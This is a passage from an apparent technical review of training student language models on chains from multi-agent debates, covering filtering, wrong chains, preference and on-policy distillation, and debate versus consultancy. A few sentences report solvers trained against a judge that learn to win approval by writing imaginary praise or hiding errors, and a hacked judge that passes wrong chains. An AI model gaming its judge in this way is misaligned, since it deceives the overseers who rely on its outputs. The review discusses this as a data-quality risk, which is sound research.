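The style of the chains may explain some of this. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares students of a later version of DeepSeek-R1 with students of gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek students had a lower training loss but did worse on reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 tended to branch into many alternatives, while gpt-oss-120b reasoned more directly towards an answer. Removing the chains that branched most often improved the DeepSeek students by 3.6% on average over five benchmarks.

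A filter against branching could conflict with the aim of teaching self-correction. A chain that corrects a mistake and starts again also changes direction, so the filter might remove the corrective trajectories that AgentArk prioritises.

### Learning from wrong chains

Wrong chains can be surprisingly good training data, which may be why filtering for correctness helped so little. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) used Qwen3-4B to generate 48,000 chains, of which 22,222 were correct and 25,778 were wrong. It trained one set of student models on only the correct chains and another on only the wrong ones. The students trained on wrong chains kept most of the improvement in mathematics.

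One explanation is that a chain with a wrong answer still contains many correct steps. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that models checked 10,000 wrong chains from each dataset and found most intermediate steps correct. The researchers then replaced about 10,000 wrong chains in a training set with new correct ones. The student averaged 43.4 on general reasoning tasks, compared with 43.7 before the replacement.

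Another explanation is that students learn more easily from text that resembles their own. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), students often learned better from model-written chains that all ended in wrong answers than from fully correct chains written by people. The students had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently.

Wrong chains may even help more than correct ones on subjects other than that of the training problems. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), training Qwen2.5-14B on correct mathematical chains improved its mathematics, but training it on wrong ones gave broader gains on other reasoning tasks. The proposed reason is that wrong chains are more varied. They also tend to come from harder problems, so differences between the effects of correct and wrong chains can partly reflect problem difficulty.

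An earlier experiment gave a less favourable result. In *Turning Dust into Gold*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on GPT-3.5's solutions to competition problems. The model solved 5.29% of test problems after training on only correct solutions and 3.03% after training on a mixture of correct and wrong ones. The researchers then trained a separate module on the wrong solutions and let the model learn when to add or subtract the module's output, which raised accuracy to 6.81%.

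The wrong solutions added only 0.23 points of that improvement, because the student scored 6.58% when Li, Yuan and colleagues used the same two-module design with correct solutions alone. They also point out that the student trained on correct solutions solved 253 problems and the one trained on wrong solutions solved 166, with only 29 in common. But two students that each solve so few problems might overlap very little anyway.

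The newer results make it reasonable to keep some failed attempts, particularly when correct chains are scarce. The case for keeping wrong chains from adversarial training is weaker. An ordinary failed attempt is usually a useful derivation with a mistake in it. A solver trained to win a judge's approval may instead write imaginary praise, as in one of DeepMind's runs, or hide its errors, as OpenAI's sneaky prover did.

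In the worked example, the hacked judge lets through 255 wrong chains. If these are failed attempts, they may do the student little harm. If they contain tricks for winning approval, SFT will teach the student to reproduce those tricks. A developer who keeps wrong chains should therefore take them from early in training, before the solver has learned to fool the judge, or from solvers that were never trained against a judge.

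### Letting the student guide the selection

The filters described so far don't take into account what the student has learned. Zhou and colleagues designed a procedure, Fold-Attempt-Revisit (FAR), that uses the student to find repetition before training and gaps afterwards. They used a public set of discussions among GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, with 1,000 questions for each of four tasks: yes/no questions, common sense, school science and grade-school mathematics.

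Fold first groups the correct solutions to each question. Two solutions belong in the same group only if they have the same kind of history and the same number of other models were right in the previous round. There are four kinds of history, in which the model was right from the start, stayed right, corrected an earlier mistake, or recovered a right answer that it had abandoned.

Within each group, Fold represents a solution as a weighted average of the student's own numerical codes for its words, with rarer words counting more. It then works out how many distinct lessons the group contains:

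number of lessons = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), rounded to a whole number

The values pᵢ are the eigenvalues of the group's similarity matrix, scaled to add up to 1. For two solutions with a similarity of 0.9, the values are 0.95 and 0.05, which give 1.22, so Fold keeps one solution. With a similarity of 0.6, the values are 0.8 and 0.2, which give 1.65, so Fold keeps both. A solution that stands for several others gets a proportionally higher learning rate.

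Folding and removing exact duplicates together cut the number of training solutions by 35% to 53%. But averaging over words ignores their order, so Fold measures similarity of vocabulary rather than logic. It would treat two different arguments that use the same words as the same.

In the Attempt step, the student works alone on each training question for which the discussion produced at least one correct solution. After Fold, Mistral-7B-Instruct still missed 14.84% of these questions and Qwen1.5-4B-Chat missed 21.26%. Training on every correct solution left almost the same number unsolved, so the extra copies helped little.

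Revisit turns the missed questions into new lessons. The student reads the question, a correct solution from the discussion and its own wrong answer, then writes a new explanation. It also writes lessons for the solved questions whose discarded solutions differ most from the one Fold kept. A program accepts a lesson only if it ends in the right answer and passes checks on format and arithmetic. The program doesn't verify every step, so it can accept a lesson that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The student then trains once on the accepted lessons, which numbered 763 for Mistral across the four tasks.

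Average accuracy on the test questions was as follows:

| Training | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 50.93% | 50.31% |
| All correct solutions | 68.67% | 63.03% |
| MAGDi, which also uses the structure of the discussion | 69.75% | 63.69% |
| Fold only | 69.41% | 64.10% |
| Complete FAR | 74.29% | 66.61% |

FAR beat MAGDi, the stronger of the two methods that use the full discussions, by 4.54 points for Mistral and 2.92 for Qwen. It beat SFT on all the correct solutions by 5.62 and 3.58 points. On three tasks that were not in the training data, its lead over SFT fell to 1.12 points for Mistral and 0.28 for Qwen.

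Fold shortened training without lowering accuracy, but nearly all the improvement came from Revisit. Zhou and colleagues tested Revisit's parts on Mistral. Writing lessons only for missed questions raised accuracy from 69.41% to 72.53%, and writing them only for solved questions raised it to 71.42%. A student that trained again on the original correct solutions instead of writing lessons reached only 69.87%.

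Revisit reduced the share of missed training questions only from 14.84% to 14.29%, or by roughly 20 questions out of 3,778, while accuracy on new questions rose by almost five points. The student's own wording may therefore matter more than covering missed questions, which fits the finding in *Shape of Thought* that students learn well from text close to their own. A useful control would have the student write lessons for randomly chosen questions, but none of the four does this.

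The discussions were cooperative, and nobody had trained the three models to attack or defend a solution. The models date from 2023, and both students were chat models, not base models. A current student might miss fewer of these questions and gain less from a second round of lessons. FAR could work on chains from a trained solver and critic, because it already puts solutions that were right from the start and solutions that a model corrected in separate groups. It would need an answer key and a game in which the solver can revise its answer after the critique.

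## Turning chains into training targets

To turn a chain that passes the filters into a training target, the developer has to decide which text the student will read, which text it will learn to write, and how training will penalise differences between its output and that target text. The students in this section learned from prompted exchanges, but developers would face the same choices with chains from an adversarially trained solver.

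### Four records from one debate

Suppose a shop cuts the price of an 80-dollar coat by 25% and later raises the reduced price by 25%, and a model has to work out the final price. The solver writes that the two changes cancel, so the coat costs 80 dollars again. The critic objects that the increase is 25% of 60, not of 80. The solver recalculates and answers 75. A developer could make any of these four records from the exchange:

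| Record | Text the student learns from | What it teaches the student to write when alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | All three messages, with the speakers' names | A solution, then an objection, then a reply |
| Winning solution | "25% off 80 is 60. 25% of 60 is 15. The coat costs 75." | A direct solution |
| One-voice chain with the correction | "The changes cancel, so the coat costs 80. But the increase is 25% of 60, not of 80, so it is 15. The coat costs 75." | A first attempt, a check and sometimes a correction |
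| Pair of chains | Better: the winning solution. Worse: "The changes cancel, so the coat costs 80." | A direct solution, with less use of the faulty shortcut |

A whole debate transcript is a poor match for the test because the student has to write both sides of the debate. It may object to a correct solution only because an objection always came next in training, and then replace the right answer with a wrong one. TRACE, the fine-tuning method in *Parameters vs. Context*, instead cuts each debate into short records to keep the student from overfitting to debate language.

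The winning solution is the easiest record to make, but it looks just like an ordinary correct chain. Its only possible advantage is that the debaters may have solved problems a single attempt would have got wrong.

As with the treasure chest, the one-voice chain may teach the student to make the mistake as well as to correct it. A developer could avoid this by keeping the faulty sentence in the text but excluding it from the loss, the number that training minimizes. The student would then be trained to continue from the mistake but not to make it.

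Students can also learn to imitate checking without actually checking anything. Luo and colleagues print one such answer, from a student trained with AgentArk, to a problem about coloured eggs. The student correctly reaches a total of 27, then writes the whole solution out again without checking it and adds that the reasoning is "correct and matches the problem statement". In the debate on the same problem, four of the five agents had confirmed a total that nobody disputed, also without checking it.

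### What imitation teaches

The SFT loss is cross-entropy, which adds −log p for each token in the record, where p is the probability the student assigns to that token. A token adds 0.69 to the loss when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 99%. Every token counts equally, so in a record with a 400-token chain and a 4-token answer, the answer supplies about 1% of the terms. The student therefore mostly learns how the teacher words and orders its steps.

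AgentArk, from February 2026, shows how much the record matters when the loss stays the same. Five copies of a teacher model debated each problem for up to three rounds, and another agent summarised the result. A separate model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked the final answers against the key. Luo and colleagues then compared four ways of training a student:

- SFT on the correct answers alone, with no reasoning.
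- Reasoning SFT, on a chain followed by the answer.
- Data augmentation, which applies SFT to up to three chains per problem that solve it in different ways.
- Process-aware distillation, which uses RL and a model that scores individual steps.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, after training on GSM8K problems. For the methods that use debates, the teacher was Qwen3-32B.

| Student | Before training | Answers alone | Reasoning SFT | Data augmentation | Process-aware |
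|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.17 | 81.35 | 86.73 | 87.11 | 89.05 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 75.28 | 63.61 | 75.77 | 77.80 | 76.88 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.10 | 56.56 | 63.23 | 66.26 | 63.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.14 | 59.59 | 69.70 | 70.78 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.93 | 37.91 | 39.04 | 48.67 | 42.84 |

All five students scored higher when trained on chains than on bare answers, by 1 to 12 points. Four of the five did worse after training on bare answers than before it. Training on varied chains improved scores further, although it also gave the students more text per problem.

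However, imitating chains did not reliably improve the student. Reasoning SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K in all twelve combinations of teacher and training set, by up to 2.6 points. Data augmentation lowered it in eleven of the twelve. Process-aware distillation raised it in all twelve, but never by more than one point.

It is also unclear how strictly Luo and colleagues filtered the chains. They say they kept only correct ones, but they list 44,838 chains for 7,473 GSM8K problems, exactly six per problem, and give the same total for each of three teachers. If these counts were taken after filtering, every agent must have solved every problem, so they probably come from before the filter.

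### Learning from worse chains

SFT shows a student what to write but not what to avoid. An early attempt to use the wrong chains as well came from Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDi*, who had GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 discuss 1,000 problems from each of five benchmarks for up to three rounds. They stored each discussion as a graph, with one node for each response and arrows to the responses in the next round. The student then trained on a weighted sum of three losses:

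L = αL⁺ + βL⁻ + γLᴵ

L⁺ is cross-entropy on the correct chains. For L⁻, a small added layer turns the student's internal representation of each chain into a score between −1 and 1, and every pair of a correct and a wrong chain adds

max(0, 1 − s⁺ + s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are their scores. If the correct chain scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, and it disappears only when the gap reaches 1. For Lᴵ, a small graph network mixes each chain's representation with those of its neighbours and predicts whether the chain is correct. The student answers without this network after training. L⁻ and Lᴵ therefore train the student to recognise good chains, and can improve its writing only indirectly, through the weights that both tasks share.

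Chen and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the student:

| Records | Losses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.17% |
| GPT-4's correct chains | L⁺ | 52.27% |
| All three models' correct chains from before the discussion | L⁺ | 53.77% |
| All correct chains, from before and after | L⁺ | 54.81% |
| All chains, correct and wrong | L⁺ and L⁻ | 55.47% |
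| All chains and the links between them | All three | 56.88% |

With the loss held fixed, better records raised accuracy by 2.54 points over GPT-4's chains. The two extra losses added another 2.07 points. But the number of records also grew at each step, so some of the 2.54-point gain may come from quantity. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the wrong chains from that of L⁻, because both were introduced together.

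In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced the graph network with one that reads the whole discussion as a single sequence of tokens. The average fell to 52.8%, lower than that of the version with no links. This suggests that a flattened debate is hard to learn from, though it doesn't test a student that learns to write whole transcripts.

Later comparisons disagree about the value of MAGDi's extra losses. In the tests of Fold-Attempt-Revisit, MAGDi scored about one point higher than SFT on all the correct solutions. But when Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) ran MAGDi on their own debates in *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, it averaged 27.15%, compared with 36.00% for SFT on the correct responses and 23.98% for Mistral-7B-Instruct before fine-tuning. MAGDi was a competitor to their own method, but that alone doesn't easily explain a gap of nearly nine points.

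Their method uses pairs of chains. The student debates with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, models with wrong answers write a reflection on their mistakes, and models with right answers give them feedback. The student first trains by SFT on the correct responses, and then on pairs of a correct and a wrong response to the same prompt. For the second stage, Zhou and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

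−log σ(β[(log p(w) − log p₀(w)) − (log p(l) − log p₀(l))]), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here w is the better chain and l is the worse one. p is the probability the student gives a whole chain, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start, the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the student makes the better chain more probable relative to the worse one.

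The loss can fall even when the better chain becomes less likely, though. With β = 0.1, if training makes the better chain about 7 times less likely (a factor of e²) and the worse one about 163,000 times less likely (e¹²), the bracket is 10 and the loss is only 0.31. This is a good reason to begin with SFT, which makes the student likely to write good chains, and to monitor p(w) during DPO.

Adding the pairs raised the average from 36.00% to 38.16%. Physics improved by 5.5 points and biology by 2.9, but accuracy on the MATH competition problems fell slightly, from 17.64% to 17.32%. One possible cause is that, after the first round, the prompts for the pairs include earlier responses, reflections and feedback, while at test time the student is given only the problem. The comparison keeps the SFT stage fixed but adds both new records and a new loss, so it can't show which of them helped.

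An unlikelihood loss discourages wrong text more directly. For each unwanted token it adds −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the student gives that token. This penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%. But most steps in a wrong chain may be correct. If a debater correctly reduced the coat's price to 60 dollars but then added 25% of 80, applying this loss to the whole chain would discourage the correct reduction too.

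TRACE, published in September 2026, therefore applies an unlikelihood loss only to final answers. It trains a student to answer questions using retrieved documents that may be wrong. The student proposes answers, Qwen3-32B criticises them, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model decides when to end the debate. Each debate yields correct answers to imitate and at most two wrong ones to suppress. The weight of each record depends on whether the student's own knowledge, the documents or both support the correct answer.

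The researchers found that this kind of fine-tuning can make a student stop too early. One student output "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom". So they added a loss that gives the later tokens of an answer more weight, and another that penalises probability the student assigns to a stopping token before the answer is complete.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, TRACE gave exactly correct answers to an average of 65.5% of questions across six tests, compared with 48.7% for ordinary SFT. Replacing the debates with the student's own answers, written with and without the documents, lowered the score to 62.7%. Removing the two losses against incomplete answers lowered it to 61.4%. The debates therefore account for only about 3 points of the 17-point gain. No ablation removed the unlikelihood loss alone, so its contribution is unknown. The records hold short answers instead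 of reasoning chains, so the result is better evidence about the losses than about what students learn from criticised reasoning.

### Practising on the student's own text

Other models wrote most of these records, which creates a problem called exposure bias. During SFT, the student predicts each token from text that a teacher wrote, so it trains only on situations the teacher reached. At test time, the student continues its own text. After its first mistake, that text may be unlike anything in the records, which makes further mistakes more likely.

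Learning to repair mistakes could make a student much more accurate. Suppose each of 60 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, and any mistake the student doesn't repair ruins the answer. A student that never repairs a mistake is right 55% of the time, while one that repairs 80% of its mistakes is right 89% of the time. Chains with corrections give the student some practice at this, but they correct the debaters' mistakes, and a small student probably makes different ones.

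In on-policy distillation, the student model generates text, and the teacher model then computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in that text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student makes a mistake, the teacher's probabilities show how the teacher would continue from there.

The loss measures the distance between two probability distributions, p for the teacher and q for the student. Three measures are common, each a sum over all possible tokens v:

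- Forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]
- Reverse KL divergence: Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)]
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: half the sum of Σ p(v) log[p(v)/m(v)] and Σ q(v) log[q(v)/m(v)], where m is the average of p and q

Suppose the student has written that the coat's price rises by 25% of, and the next token is either 80 or 60. The student gives the wrong token, 80, a probability of 60%. The losses depend as follows on how firmly the teacher rejects that token:

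| Teacher's probability for 80 | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.01% | 0.92 | 4.85 | 0.27 |

Reverse KL grows without limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero, whereas Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. But when several good continuations exist, reverse KL has the advantage of letting the student settle on one. Forward KL pushes the student to cover them all, and a student that covers two ways of writing a program may start with one and finish with the other. On average, SFT on text sampled from a teacher has the same effect as minimizing forward KL along that text.

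*MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) combines on-policy distillation with debate. The student writes a response, and two teachers debate the problem without seeing that response. Each teacher answers independently, reads the other's answer and revises its own. The teachers then give token probabilities for the student's response, with the debate transcript in their prompts. The student never sees the transcript, so it has to learn to respond as if it had read the debate.

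The researchers predicted that Jensen–Shannon divergence would suit tasks with many steps of tool use, where a few extreme losses could destabilise training, and that reverse KL would suit programming. They tested this with teachers of 14 and 8 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, changing only the divergence:

| Divergence | Tool use | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 21.72% | 40.66% |
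| Reverse KL | 22.16% | 48.12% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 25.69% | 44.71% |

The prediction held for both kinds of task. With forward KL, the student did worse at programming than before training, when it scored 41.50%.

A separate ablation on the same models used the better divergence for each task and changed where the supervision came from:

| Training | Tool use | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruct model | 18.65% | 41.50% |
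| SFT on text by both teachers | 21.48% | 40.77% |
| On-policy, stronger teacher only | 23.26% | 44.41% |
| On-policy, both teachers, no debate | 24.14% | 41.97% |
| On-policy, both teachers, after a debate | 23.95% | 46.60% |
| The same, weighted by the teachers' confidence | 25.69% | 48.12% |

Debate raised the programming score by 4.6 points compared with using the same two teachers without debate. Teachers that haven't debated may assign high probability to different programs, and averaging their probabilities can produce a mixture of both. On tool use, debate made a difference only when Wang and colleagues also weighted each teacher by its stated confidence. Changing the divergence moved the scores by 4.0 points on tool use and 7.5 on programming, so it mattered at least as much as the debate.

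Weighting the teachers by confidence adds 1.7 points on tool use, a surprisingly large gain given how little the weights vary. After the debate, each teacher gives a confidence score from 0 to 100, and its weight is proportional to e^(confidence/100). Teachers with scores of 95 and 75 get weights of 55% and 45%, and even scores of 100 and 0 would give only 73% and 27%. The tool-use results come from single runs, so some of the gain may be noise.

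The 4-billion-parameter student also beat its larger teacher on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, by 29.83% to 25.57%, but Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the best training checkpoint. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems they did not use for this choice, the student scored 66.42% and the teacher 75.13%. All the models had their extended reasoning turned off, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning chains.

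On-policy distillation also needs the teachers' token probabilities throughout training, which rules out many commercial models, and MAD-OPD requires the teachers to share the student's vocabulary. A developer who has saved only the chains from an adversarially trained solver can use them for SFT, preference pairs or unlikelihood, but needs the solver itself for on-policy distillation.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a stronger teacher. The student writes an answer and a weaker model criticises it. In the coat problem, the critic might only suggest checking what the second percentage applies to. A frozen copy of the student, given this criticism, produces token probabilities, and the student learns to match them without seeing the criticism. When the student makes new kinds of mistakes, the critic comments on those.

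The criticism has to be good enough to follow. Jin and colleagues keep it only if it is relevant and the student reaches the correct answer after reading it, so they need an answer key. Before any training, criticism from Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 60 competition problems from 71.67% to 75.00%, a difference of two problems. Jin and colleagues report that the trained student also improved from epoch to epoch. This approach would suit a critic from adversarial training if the filter removed its bluffs.

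AgentArk's process-aware distillation also works on the student's own text, but supplies less detail. Luo and colleagues train a reward model to score steps by how well they fit the debaters' consensus, and RL then favours the attempts with the highest total scores. Training took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, roughly 27 times the GPU time of reasoning SFT, which took about six hours on one GPU. On GSM8K, plain SFT on varied chains gave better results for four of the five students.

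### Choosing the student

Almost all the students in these studies were already instruction-tuned, and so not base models:

| Method | Students | State before training |
|---|---|---|
| MAGDi | Mistral-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Instruction-tuned |
| Debate and Reflect | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned |
| AgentArk | Three Qwen3 models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B | Instruction-tuned, except possibly Gemma-7B |
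| MAD-OPD | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned |
| TRACE | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned |
| On-policy critique distillation | Qwen3-4B-Base, for reasoning | Pretrained only |

Only Qwen3-4B-Base is clearly a base model. Gemma-7B may be one, since the pretrained release has that name, but Luo and colleagues don't specify the version.

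A pretrained-only model has no settled answer format. It may solve a problem and then start another, or give the answer in a format the scoring program can't read. Fine-tuning on almost any consistently formatted examples should fix this, so a large improvement in a base model may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Gemma-7B's results fit this explanation. It was the only AgentArk student that improved on GSM8K after training on bare GSM8K answers, and it gained the most from chains.

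On-policy methods are also hard to start from a base model. If the student's first attempts ramble or never reach an answer, the teacher has to score text that no good solution would contain. A developer could first use SFT on a modest number of clean chains until the student reliably writes complete solutions, then switch to on-policy training.

An instruction-tuned student has the opposite problem, because it already has a way of reasoning that new chains may disrupt. This could explain why reasoning SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy. But accuracy also fell when the chains came from debates between copies of Qwen3-8B, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation. Messages written for other debaters may also be poor examples of how to write a solution alone.

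### Size gaps and forgetting

A much larger teacher isn't always more useful. With the same two teachers, MAD-OPD raised the overall average by 6.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter student but only 5.3 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller student rarely writes anything the teachers could successfully continue. Luo and colleagues found a similar limit when they increased the number of debaters from five to 10 and 20. Qwen3-8B improved slightly, while Qwen3-0.6B didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

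Luo and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that the size of the reward model matters more than the size of the student. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 42.63% over four training sets whether the reward model had 0.6 or 8 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B, the larger reward model raised the average from 88.52% to 88.59%.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the training records don't cover. After reasoning SFT on mathematics chains from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.10% to 75.28%, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 49.29% to 45.04%. With process-aware distillation on the same problems, medical accuracy held at 49.37%, but GSM8K accuracy reached only 52.34%. Its RL step penalizes moving away from the original student, which may explain why the model kept its medical accuracy but improved less on GSM8K.

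Some of these losses come from poor chains rather than forgetting. When Gemma-7B was trained on a Gemma 3 teacher's chains about medical exam questions, its accuracy on such questions fell to 42.03%. A developer who tested only mathematics would miss both declines, and one who tested only unrelated subjects might mistake the effect of poor chains for forgetting.

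## Whether the student's final answers improve

Several studies also trained a student on chains or labels from a similar process without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to the student's answers.

### Debate against consultancy

The most direct comparison comes from questions about images. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models, which read both text and images, on chains from debates and on chains from consultancy. They started with four such models of about 7 billion parameters. When two models disagreed about a question, each was prompted to defend its own answer for two rounds in front of a judge.

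The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It couldn't see the image, so it relied on the debaters' descriptions and arguments. In consultancy, the judge heard from only one of the two models and could question it. The consultant therefore faced some challenge too, but only from a judge that couldn't see the image.

The reasoning chains came from the judge rather than the debaters. The judge was prompted to list each debater's premises, score them from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, drop any premise without full marks, and check the rest against that debater's description of the image. The same 32-billion-parameter model then extracted a reasoning chain from the verdict, and the student learned to write this chain from the question and the image. The chains were not filtered against an answer key.

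Neither student was a base model. LLaVA-1.5-7B had taken no part in the debates, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B had been one of the debaters. Adhikari and Lapata tested each student on a benchmark that had supplied none of its training chains. MMMU contains college-level questions, MME contains yes/no questions about perception and cognition, and MathVista contains mathematical questions about pictures. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

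| Student | Training | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 33.5 | 69.1 | 33.7 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Consultancy chains | 33.3 | 59.3 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Debate chains | 36.6 | 75.4 | 44.4 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | None | 46.4 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Consultancy chains | 47.7 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Debate chains | 51.1 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 67.5 |

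Debate chains produced the better student in all six comparisons. Consultancy chains made LLaVA-1.5 slightly worse on average and lowered its score on the yes/no questions of MME by almost ten points. Debate chains improved it by 6.8 points. The stronger LLaVA-OneVision improved by 1.8 points with consultancy chains and 4.3 with debate chains.

The paper's text gives LLaVA-OneVision's gain on MMMU as 6.3 points, but the scores in its table, 46.4 and 51.1, differ by 4.7. The 6.3 is probably a mistake, since it matches LLaVA-1.5's gain on MME.

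For LLaVA-1.5, the 8.7-point gap between debate and consultancy is far too large to be sampling error. For LLaVA-OneVision, the gap is 2.5 points, about two standard errors. The standard error is about 1.3 points with 847 questions from MMMU, 2,374 from MME and 540 from MathVista, if the two students' mistakes are independent. It doesn't account for differences between training runs.

The debate chains may have been better simply because more of them were right. On the questions where two models disagreed, the judge's accuracy averaged about 59% after debates and 53% after consultancies. Consultancy also had a structural problem, because each disagreement led to one debate but two consultancies, one for each model. This produced 17,318 consultancy chains and 8,659 debate chains. The consultants usually persuaded the judge much more often than they were right.

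Suppose there are 100 yes/no disagreements, each between one model that is right and one that is wrong. Suppose also that the judge sides with 80% of the consultants who are right and 70% of those who are wrong, and that its two decisions in each disagreement are independent. Its accuracy is (80 + 30) / 200 = 55%, close to the real figure. It sides with both consultants in 56 of the disagreements and with neither in 6, so the student would train on 62 pairs of chains that reach opposite conclusions about the same picture. Debate chains can also conflict, because different pairs of models may debate the same question, but a single debate always ends in one verdict.

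The debate judge also had two descriptions of the image, while the consultancy judge had only one. A second description could help even if the two models never replied to each other. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments on short stories, a judge that read two separate consultants side by side did nearly as well as one that read a debate. Adhikari and Lapata's result is good evidence that debate makes a better unfiltered training set than consultancy. It is weaker evidence that the arguments improved the reasoning in the chains, because Adhikari and Lapata did not run a comparison limited to chains that ended in the right answer.

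### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Adhikari and Lapata fine-tuned each student once, while Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, repeated the cycle of debate and fine-tuning five times. Three copies of a model debate each problem for two rounds, and the majority answer at the end replaces an answer key. Some copies then become generation models, each trained on its own first answers that matched the majority. Others become critic models, trained on debates that ended in the majority answer, including some that began with a different one. In the single-agent version, one model trains on the responses that matched the majority.

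On MATH competition problems from the three easier levels, the specialised version of Microsoft's Phi-3 improved from 58.8% after one cycle to 66.0% after five, and Mistral improved from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single-agent versions stopped improving after one cycle and then got worse. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. A model that trains repeatedly on its own agreed answers writes increasingly similar solutions, while copies that train on separate data stay different from each other.

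However, these scores come from groups of models that debate during the test. One of the ablations is closer to a student that answers alone. It uses a single model after one cycle of fine-tuning on debate responses, with no debate at test time. Its accuracy on MATH was as follows:

| Model | Untrained, alone | Fine-tuned, alone | Untrained, in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 48.9% | 55.7% |
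| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 50.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 | 46.8% | 48.8% | 51.6% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, about 40% of what a debate added without any training. Most of the individual gains are about as large as the standard error of a single score. On grade-school problems the average gain was 6.0 points, but most of it came from Mistral, which improved from 35.6% to 51.2%, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than before. All four models were already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them base models.

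Subramaniam and colleagues also tested fine-tuning without a debate. Copies of a model answered independently, and they trained one model on the responses that matched the majority. Copies of the trained model then voted on answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the debating groups, but the gains from fine-tuning one model can be compared. Across the four models and three tasks, fine-tuning on voted responses improved the voting groups by an average of 2.3 points, and fine-tuning on debate responses improved the debating groups by 1.7.

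Debating groups had less room to improve on arithmetic, where two of them already scored above 96%. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that training on responses selected through debate worked better than training on responses selected by a vote.

Criticism wasn't essential either. In a cooperative variant, copies of GPT-3.5 were prompted to combine their solutions instead of criticising them. Multiagent fine-tuning raised the group's accuracy from 53.6% to 56.4% on MATH and from 81.8% to 84.0% on grade-school problems. With debate, the gains were 4.9 and 2.3 points. Debate's larger gain on MATH may mean that criticism helps with harder problems, but each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

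Some improvements in final answers may have little to do with better arguments. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trained models on debates using preference learning, then examined transcripts of the models working alone. The trained models made fewer calculation errors, but their responses were also shorter and less likely to be cut off. A model that used to reach the length limit can score higher just by finishing its answers. Researchers could check for this by counting unfinished answers before and after training.

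### Adversarial and supportive remarks

In *SAIE Framework*, Loem, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) had already asked whether a model learns more from being challenged than from being helped. The student was Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 780 million or 3 billion parameters. Its partner was GPT-3.5, whose weights stayed fixed. After a warm-up on 10% of the training data, the student answered each remaining problem and revised its answer over three rounds of remarks from the partner.

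The partner knew the correct answer. If the learner was wrong, the partner corrected the mistake. If the learner was right, the partner challenged it anyway. Loem and colleagues compared this mixture with corrections and encouragement only, with challenges only, and with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger learner's accuracy, answering alone, was:

| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
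| No discussion | 14.21% | 66.75% | 48.58% |
| Supportive remarks only | 17.05% | 67.43% | 50.03% |
| Adversarial remarks only | 16.13% | 66.56% | 48.43% |
| Mixture | 18.89% | 69.03% | 51.13% |

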